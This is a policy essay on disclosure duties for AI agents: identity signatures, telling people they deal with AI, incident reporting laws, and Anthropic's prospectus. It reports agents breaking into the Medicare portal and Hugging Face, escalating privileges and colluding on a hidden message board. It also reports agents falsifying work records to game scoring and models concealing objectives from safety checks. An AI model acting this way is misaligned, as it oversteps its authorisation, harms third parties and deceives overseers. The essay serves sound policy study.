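A supplier's signature doesn't have to include the user's name. In its simplest form, it shows only which agent a request comes from, such as ChatGPT agent. The shop can then complain to the supplier, but it can't distinguish abusive users from honest ones, so it might block everyone who uses that agent.

The supplier could add a pseudonym, a random label that stays the same for one user at one shop. The printer shop might know her as 7F3A and a bookshop as 92KD, so the two couldn't match their records by comparing labels. If she submitted fifty false returns under 7F3A, the shop could block that label and ask the supplier to investigate. The supplier would keep the link to her real name and could reveal it under a court order.

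Some cryptographic methods hide the link even from the company that issues the credential. The supplier confirms that someone is a genuine customer by signing a token without seeing its number, and the shop later checks the signature. This adds little privacy when the agent runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier sees every page the agent visits anyway. Hiding the link also makes abuse harder to trace.

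These methods matter most while the user is browsing without an account. Once the office manager logs in to return her printer, the shop has her name and address, and the signature adds only that she uses an agent and which company supplies it. That could still hurt her if the shop showed higher prices to agents, so a duty to identify works better alongside a rule against using the signature to set prices. A signed statement that "the customer approved this return at 2:14 p.m." could also prove that the agent had authority for that one action without revealing the rest of her conversation with it.

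### Agents that email or phone people

A person who answers a phone call cannot check an agent's signature, as a website can, so they need to be told that the caller is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, the companies that supply AI systems under their own name, to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The systems must make this clear no later than the first interaction, unless the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Large companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

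Suppose an agent phones a restaurant in Lyon to book a table, using a voice that sounds human. The person who answers is talking directly to an AI system, and that isn't obvious. The agent should therefore say at the start of the call that it is an AI.

How the duty applies to email is less clear. If an agent writes to a stranger from the office manager's account and answers the replies by itself, the stranger is interacting with the agent as much as the restaurant was, and the manager's name at the bottom makes the message look human. If the agent only drafts a message that she reads and sends, she is communicating with the stranger herself, and the duty probably doesn't apply. An email she approves with a quick click falls between these two cases. Because people approve requests so readily, it would be safer to treat a long exchange of such emails as a conversation with AI.

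The duty in Article 50 concerns how the system is designed, so the supplier of a business platform probably can't satisfy it just by telling customers to add a notice. The supplier could include the notice in outgoing messages by default and make it hard to remove. The stranger would still not learn which company supplied the agent or whether the office manager had read the message, because Article 50 requires only disclosure that the agent is AI. That right to know covers an employee who chats with the agent through a shop's help window, but not the shop's web server.

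Disclosure can disadvantage some users, because recipients may ignore messages marked as AI. This would be unfair to someone who relies on an agent because of a disability or because they write poorly in the recipient's language. If every email carried the same notice, people would also stop noticing it. If accurate, a line such as "written by an AI assistant for Ana Ruiz, who reads the replies" would reduce both problems.

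### People whose messages an agent reads

An agent can also affect people without contacting them. When the office manager's agent searches her email for "printer", it may find a message in which a colleague writes that the printer is jammed again and that he'll be in hospital on Friday. The supplier receives the whole message, and the colleague won't hear about it.

An agent that handles a user's email may pass messages to a second company and sometimes a third, the model developer, and may use them in later tasks. These risks go beyond those senders already faced, such as having their email forwarded or scanned for spam by email companies. The user's consent is also a poor substitute for the sender's. If the user lets a supplier train its models on her interactions, she may also be letting it train on her colleague's words.

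Telling every correspondent would be impractical. An inbox may contain messages from thousands of people, and few would want a notice each time someone they once wrote to connected an agent. Under European data protection law, a company that obtains a person's data from someone else normally has to inform that person. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the company can instead make the information public and protect people in other ways. The law exempts individuals acting for purely personal reasons, but not the companies that supply their tools. An employer that uses an agent usually bears most of the duty.

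Correspondents can't refuse, so limits on what the supplier does with their messages protect them better than a notice would. The agent could fetch only messages from the printer shop instead of searching the whole mailbox. The supplier could delete those messages when the task ends and keep them out of training by default. A public page should state which of these limits apply, so that the colleague can find out what happens to his messages without an account.

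## What governments and the public are told when agents go wrong

The office manager's colleague can read on a supplier's public page how an agent is meant to treat his messages. If the agent does something else, he depends on somebody to report it. An incident is an event, in testing or in use, in which an agent caused harm or acted outside its authority. Sometimes only the supplier knows that an incident happened.

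### Kinds of incident

When an agent harms someone in ordinary use, the harm tends to become known because that person complains. If a retailer's agent refuses a shopper a refund she is owed, she will probably complain, even if she never learns that software made the decision.

An unauthorised action during testing is harder for outsiders to notice. For example, an agent given a practice task by its supplier might break into a real company's systems to complete it. The company may see signs of the intrusion in its logs or see nothing. Often only the supplier's records show where the intrusion came from.

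In a near miss, the agent attempts something harmful but a safeguard or luck stops it. For example, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes an OpenAI agent that tried to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and then broke into a different government website. A reporting rule that covers only damage would miss the failed attempt, which harmed nobody but was as good a sign as the successful one that the agent would ignore a barrier.

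### The Australian Medicare portal

While researching medical spending, the agent did get into one website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

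This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI did not notice at the time. Its security team recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching through billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told the Australian government another 29 days after that.

In November a minister released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened next. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for the public to report security flaws. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, according to Information Age.

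The public learned of the breach on 24 September, Australian time, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called its way of notifying the government "unacceptable". OpenAI had an earlier chance to raise the matter in person, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting doesn't show that Altman knew about the breach.

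OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the announcement came 14 days later. The government needed some of those 14 days to check the report and close the hole, but the portal was offline for the last nine. During that time, a ministerial staffer worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish without the government's consent. Governments have reputations to protect too, so a duty to tell the government does not guarantee that the public will hear soon afterwards.

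### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

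Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its data had been affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

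OpenAI therefore told Hugging Face and the public quickly once it understood what had happened, but it took much longer to reach that understanding. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

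The first announcement was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) presented the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions, but METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. A week after the announcement, OpenAI added in an update that the agents had used accounts on four other services. Even with these gaps, it was better to publish and update later than to wait, because Hugging Face could already act on the basic facts.

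No independent party has checked how OpenAI detected the incident or whom it told. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It said that it had set up the tests incorrectly, that some of them went back to April, and that a harmful software package made by one model ran on 15 systems. If the earliest break-in was also in April, at least three months passed before the public heard about it.

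| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agents | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's |
| Who was affected | Services Australia | Hugging Face; accounts on four other services | Three organisations |
| Who found out | OpenAI, 54 days later | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI on 19 and 20 July | Anthropic made the disclosure |
| Victim told | 10 September, after 83 days | Already knew; OpenAI admitted its part on 20 July | Unclear |
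| Government told | In the same email | OpenAI's account of its first response names no agency | Unclear |
| Public told | 24 September, after 97 days, by the government | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July, by Anthropic |

Ranking the two companies by these dates alone would be unfair, because a company that searches billions of old runs will find incidents that a less careful competitor never discovers. Still, OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach had little to do with detection. OpenAI had recorded the breach two weeks before it published its long account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and it told Australia two weeks after publishing that account.

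### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents to an authority. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, though the European Commission could enforce it only from August 2026.

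| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A similar list of incidents | A "serious incident" |
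| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

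Three of the four parts of California's definition require physical injury or a catastrophe. They cover death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

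The remaining part applies, even if nobody is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover deception during a test that the developer designed to provoke it.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the requirement to report "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make a first report about serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

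None of these duties requires the developer to tell the victim. California also exempts the reports from its public-records law, although the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

### How the laws would apply to the three incidents

The Medicare breach was probably not reportable in California, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around a government website's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. If the law had applied, the 15-day reporting period would have run from about 12 August to 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

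The Hugging Face incident is a closer case because of the rule on deception. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify records of their own work, and that about 7% of the records it examined contained small falsifications. The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke falsification. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and that the incident didn't show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. The second argument would be awkward because OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world in a blog post.

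| | California | New York, if already in force | EU, with the code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Doubtful, given the low impact |
| Hugging Face | Arguable; due by 4 August | Arguable; due by 23 July | Probably reportable; due by 25 July |
| Three organisations | Probably not, without deception of Anthropic | Probably not, for the same reason | Arguable, as cybersecurity breaches |

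The deadlines in the Hugging Face case run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. What EU law requires also depends on which model was responsible. A prototype that OpenAI used only internally did most of the damage, and the AI Act excludes models that a company uses for research before putting them on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part.

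A regulator might also argue that OpenAI discovered the problem earlier. On 5 July its staff opened a security incident after agents had taken control of an internal service, although the leaders who handled it did not realize that the agents were communicating. A fifteen-day period starting then would have ended on 20 July. Laws that count time from discovery need to specify whether a company has discovered something when one team sees it or only when a manager understands it.

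### The gap in US law

The United States has no general federal rule requiring companies to report when AI agents go wrong. According to a Reuters explainer of 16 September, carried by CNA, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the behaviour triggers an existing rule. Those rules cover particular kinds of damage. Every state requires notice when certain personal information leaks, and federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance. Listed companies must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

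As far as anyone knows, the Medicare agent reached no personal information, so even an American victim of the same breach might have had no right to be told. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

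Congress had two relevant proposals before it in mid-September. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to escape human oversight. The other proposal would create a duty of care, requiring companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence of those steps. The reporting bill comes closer to ensuring that incidents are disclosed. A duty of care might reveal an incident if the secretary asked for evidence, but it would not require companies to report one themselves.

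The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that hides known security weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand internal documents, but the public usually doesn't see them unless a case follows. A company that has never promised anything about its tests is also harder to accuse of deception than one that has made a misleading statement.

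### The UK enquiries

Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, said in October that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and launches of agents. It also contacted companies that help developers test models, to find out what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place. The enquiries were still open then.

Organisations have a stronger duty to report to the ICO than to the FTC. They must report a personal-data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the ICO's remit is personal data, so this duty would not apply if an agent stole only a company's source code, however worrying the agent's behaviour.

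### Australia's response

Australia has gone further than most countries in promising a reporting duty that covers testing. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of "misaligned behaviour". That last phrase could cover near misses, which the American laws largely leave out.

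An Australian review asks officials to consider requiring companies to notify the government immediately when their models go rogue, but it sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The announcement sounded firmer, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to do this. The details will depend on national standards that the government promised by the end of the year and a law it plans for 2027. According to HeadTopics, the standards should specify how companies notify the government, which ought to prevent another notification from being emailed to a public inbox.

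Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the parliamentary inquiry the company supports mandatory reporting. That is easy to promise before anyone has defined what would trigger a report. The government could also be more open, since it published the review's recommendations but kept the report and its findings private.

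### How early reports help others

Services Australia's portal stayed open for 88 days after the agent got in. OpenAI knew about the weakness for more than a month of that time, but Services Australia could not fix it until it knew too. Any criminal who found the flaw could have used it. Australia's home affairs minister claims that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. Even if the true figure is fifty times longer, or about 21 days, 29 days was too long to wait.

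Early reports also let people combine evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were investigating the same attack only when they compared findings on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. If OpenAI had reported its 5 July security incident to an authority, and Hugging Face had sent its evidence there too, someone might have noticed sooner that the same OpenAI service appeared in both.

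Other developers could also learn from the reports. Within a few months, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations from tests that should have contained them. If one company had reported the problem when it first appeared, the other could have checked its own tests. Companies can warn each other without a law, but one that knows of a weakness in its own tests may hesitate to tell a competitor.

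### Too many reports, too much detail, too little looking

A broad duty to report could produce more reports than anyone can read, and regulators could easily miss a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in ten million broke a rule in some minor way, every billion runs would produce 100 reports. Services Australia took five days to confirm a single email about a real break-in, and then classed the incident as low impact.

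Narrowing the trigger to deaths and catastrophes solves that problem by excluding nearly every incident in the table. A better test would be whether the agent entered someone else's system without permission. This test is fairly easy to apply and would have covered all three cases. Companies could report near misses as totals every few months, with details of any that revealed something new.

Publishing too early can also help attackers. If OpenAI had described the Medicare flaw on its blog on 12 August, it would have alerted criminals before Services Australia could fix it. That is a good reason to tell the victim before the public, but it doesn't justify keeping the incident secret indefinitely. A deadline for publication, perhaps 30 days after the victim has fixed the flaw, would prevent that.

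The more serious worry is that companies will stop looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through old records. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that never checks its records has nothing to report and breaks no rule. Heavy penalties give companies even more reason not to look. Australia is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems, so a company's own report could become evidence against it.

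Outside investigators face the same difficulty, since those who need an invitation from developers have a reason to be tactful. METR stands by its conclusions about Hugging Face, but acknowledges that it knew its report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders next time, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction.

Australia partly addresses this by giving companies that report in time some protection from penalties. That helps only if the protection covers late discovery and not the harm itself. Otherwise, a company could break into a hospital's systems and escape punishment by reporting it promptly. The law should also require developers to search their records. It could set a minimum, such as automatic monitoring of every test in which an agent might reach the internet, and treat a failure to look as a separate offence.

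### A short notice followed by an investigation

A first notice can be brief, but it needs to tell the victim when the agent got in, what it accessed, whether it left anything behind and whom to call. OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained much of this and offered a briefing. Its main faults were that it was sent too late and to the wrong address.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation into why an agent acted as it did should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive people. The investigation should then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned changes would fix the problem. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts.

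The initial notice and the later investigation serve different readers. A security team at Hugging Face can use a list of stolen credentials within minutes, while a regulator deciding whether OpenAI should resume its tests needs to know the cause. A law that sets one deadline for both will either delay the notice or rush the investigation.

### Confidential reporting, as in aviation

Aviation keeps reports used for learning separate from those that may lead to punishment. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and warn the industry about hazards.

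People use the system partly because it protects them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator will usually not impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents immediately to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them and publishes its findings.

An AI version could work the same way. A developer would confidentially report its agent's failed attempt on the Australian health institute, and other developers would receive a description of the behaviour without the company's name. The victim and a regulator would learn of the break-in at the Medicare portal by a fixed deadline, and the public would learn of it eventually. Because a separate body would collect reports of near misses, the regulator would not have to choose between learning from them and punishing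 them.

Anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation, however. Thousands of pilots might have missed the same warning light, but only a few companies train the most powerful models, and insiders could probably guess which one had 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Pilots also file their own reports, whereas a company's lawyers usually have to approve its reports first. Confidential reporting would reveal what a company would rather keep quiet only if its engineers could report directly.

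Those engineers would need protection from their employer, which could often work out who had reported a particular test. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Lawmakers would have to extend that protection to reports of near misses, which may involve neither but are the most useful events for a reporting system to collect.

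## What investors are told

California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, but anyone can read the prospectus a company gives investors before selling them shares. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) describes the company as the first developer of the most advanced models to list on a stock market. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

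### How securities disclosure works

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Most of this document is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, management and risks. The SEC reviews it and can ask for changes, but doesn't vouch for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is on the SEC's website, states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The law is meant to give investors the facts they need to decide for themselves whether the shares are worth buying.

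Those are the "material" facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether a possible event is material depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion can therefore matter more than a certain loss of $100 million.

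The risk factors section of the prospectus describes what could make the investment lose money. After listing, the company must update this section in its annual and interim reports and file short notices of certain major events.

If a prospectus misstates a material fact, or leaves out one that readers need to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For later reports, investors generally have to prove that the company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about whether they were.

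A company can prepare its prospectus in private. Anthropic (2026) submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, almost five months before the public filing. But a company must publish the prospectus and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide by the software vendor AllMind. Readers can therefore compare the June draft with the October version to see how Anthropic changed its warnings after its models broke into real companies' systems.

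### Whose losses count

Securities law protects investors' money, so a problem can be serious for the people an agent affects and still not be material to investors. Suppose a fault in an agent built on Claude leads to false returns that cost 10,000 small shops $1,000 each. Even if Anthropic repaid every shop, the $10 million would be about 0.03% of its roughly $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. An investor could reasonably ignore a loss of that size.

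If Anthropic had hidden a serious fault and its shares fell from $83 to $60 when the truth came out, someone who had bought 100 shares in the offering could claim up to $2,300 under securities law. A shop that lost the same amount because of the fault would get nothing under that law and would have to bring a different kind of case.

Anthropic's legal form narrows this gap a little. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware, where it is incorporated, also requires it to report to shareholders on that purpose and those people's interests at least every two years. The report could cover harm to shops, but only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the shops, can sue directors for getting the balance wrong.

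### What Anthropic tells investors about agents

Anthropic's October filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors. SpaceX, which also listed in 2026, devoted 38 of its filing's more than 250 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's risk section has more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, and would take most people about five hours to read.

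According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that its models could act against a user's intent, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems. The company adds that the consequences could grow more severe as models become more autonomous. Boston 25 News quotes a related warning that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

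In a revised prospectus filed in early November, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic states that four of its models "gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems" during sessions with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. It says it notified those affected. Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report on the filing, describes one case in which an early version of a model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator rights, changed settings and reached one person's private information. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden what they did or worked together.

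The company also acknowledges that, because its models increasingly write its code and carry out its research, AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company says models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". This affects how much an employer should rely on a system card, because a low rate of misbehaviour in next year's card could mean either that the model is safer or that its misbehaviour is harder for testers to detect.

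The passages on liability are the most useful to business customers. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic expects that customers may bring claims against it even when they configured and supervised the agent themselves. The company also describes the law on automated decisions as unsettled, and acknowledges that the liability limits in its own terms may not prove "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident. A retailer negotiating with Anthropic over who pays for mistaken refunds could cite that acknowledgement.

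Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. The company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily pay small claims, such as one for a wrongly returned printer. But after a catastrophe, Anthropic and its insurers might be unable to pay everyone who was harmed.

### Large customers and large bills

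Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Many customers have no long-term contract, so a large customer can leave if it dislikes how the agents behave.

Another 48% of revenue in the first half of the year came through the marketplaces of cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports. (The two groups may overlap.) These marketplaces put another company between Anthropic and the people who use its models. This also affects safety, because Anthropic's identity checks on customers vary with how they reach its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

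The accounts also show that Anthropic is under pressure to grow. By the end of September, it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and its managers say they must expand revenue rapidly to pay for this. Anyone judging the company's promises to delay a risky product should know how much money a delay could cost it, though the pressure doesn't prove that it will take less care over safety.

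### What users and site operators would still want to know

Press accounts of the prospectus mention no failure rates by task. The office manager can learn from them that models may act against her intent, but not how often an agent built on Claude orders the wrong item or submits a form without permission. The shop owner can't learn how to recognise such an agent or whom to call about a false return. The prospectus may include some details that reporters left out, but a shop owner is unlikely to look there for a complaints address.

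Anthropic's voluntary announcement in July came closer to giving a failure rate. The company had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The tests were hacking exercises, so investors can infer little from the figure about shopping or email, but it is more informative than a warning that unauthorised access could happen.

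The same press accounts give no figure for safety spending, although they report the cost of computing and the chief executive's salary. US accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but not to list safety research separately. The closest the accounts come is Newsbomb's report that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter, thezvi, thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, it may be because investors dislike such sacrifices.

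A safety spending figure would be a poor guide for users, because a company could spend a billion dollars on safety and still sell an agent that submits returns without asking the user first.

### OpenAI, which has not listed

OpenAI isn't planning to go public before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz. It still can't legally defraud the people who buy its shares privately, and large investors can negotiate for detailed accounts that the public doesn't see.

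| Information | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or loss | Audited accounts, with an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 | What the company announces, and press leaks |
| Dependence on large customers | Five customers, about 25% of revenue | No duty to publish |
| Computing commitments | About $895 billion | Announced deals, and what listed partners report |
| Doubts about insurance and its own liability limits | In the risk factors | No duty to publish |
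| Break-ins by its agents | Announced in July, before the public filing | Announced in July, with a long report in August |
| Safety tests | System cards | System cards |

The first four rows show the extra information disclosed because investors have a right to it. Anthropic might have published some of this anyway, but few private companies choose to publish their losses or their doubts about their own contracts. A stock market listing made little difference to the last two rows, because both companies published that information before either had sold shares to the public.

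Another company's filing can also reveal a private company's secrets. *Anthropic's S-1*, which the private-share dealer Augment wrote before the public filing, notes that a competitor's prospectus had already revealed Anthropic's largest known contract. Microsoft's reports to its shareholders show how its stake in OpenAI affects its profits. OpenAI sells similar agents under the same unsettled law, so its customers can learn something from Anthropic's warnings about liability and insurance.

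### The four-day rule and a hard case

According to CNA, a listed company must file a notice within four business days of judging a cybersecurity incident material. The notice must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. Suppose a listed supplier's agent, working from the supplier's servers, breaks into the printer shop's database. Whether the supplier must report the break-in depends on how the SEC defines an incident.

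Item 106 of the SEC's Regulation S-K defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of information in them. These include systems the company uses as well as those it owns, so a cloud provider's servers can count.

The break-in at the shop meets the first part, since the agent worked through the supplier's machines. It probably fails the second, because the systems in danger belong to the shop. The SEC wrote the rule for companies that suffer attacks, and it is a poor fit for a company whose product carries one out.

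| What the agent does | Through the supplier's systems? | Endangers systems the supplier owns or uses? | An incident under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into an unconnected shop | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Takes over one of the supplier's internal services, then attacks the shop | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Breaks into a company that stores the supplier's data | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The Hugging Face attack resembles the last two rows, because agents had taken control of an internal OpenAI service and OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer. The Medicare breach resembles the first row. These comparisons are interpretations of the text, which a court or the SEC could read more broadly.

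An incident that meets the definition must also be material before the company has to report it. If the break-in costs the shop $1 million, that is less than 0.0001% of Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion at listing. The SEC also expects companies to consider damage to their reputation, lawsuits and regulators' reactions. A small break-in could be material if it led large customers to leave, since a 1% fall in the share price would cost investors $15 billion.

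A company can't put off the four-day deadline by unreasonably delaying its decision on whether an incident is material. If OpenAI had been listed and had decided on 20 July that the Hugging Face attack was material, the notice would have been due on 24 July, three days after OpenAI announced its role. The rule would have been more useful for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took much longer to report, but it probably doesn't cover that breach.

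The supplier's notice also goes to investors, so the rule doesn't require the supplier to tell the shop. If the shop is a listed company, it must report a material break-in to its own investors, but it may not know whose agent was responsible.

### Boilerplate or an enforceable record

Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before they go public. A sceptic would say that these sections mainly protect companies, because a company that warns about everything from chip shortages to human extinction can answer almost any later complaint by citing a warning. Courts often dismiss claims about optimistic forecasts that came with specific warnings. A 1995 law also protects forecasts, excluding those in initial public offerings, and can cover Anthropic's later reports.

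Some of Anthropic's warnings fit this description. NDTV Profit reports the company's warning that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. No event could prove that warning false, and customers can't act on it.

But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its Google+ social network. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to state plainly that four of its models did enter other people's systems, instead of warning only that they might.

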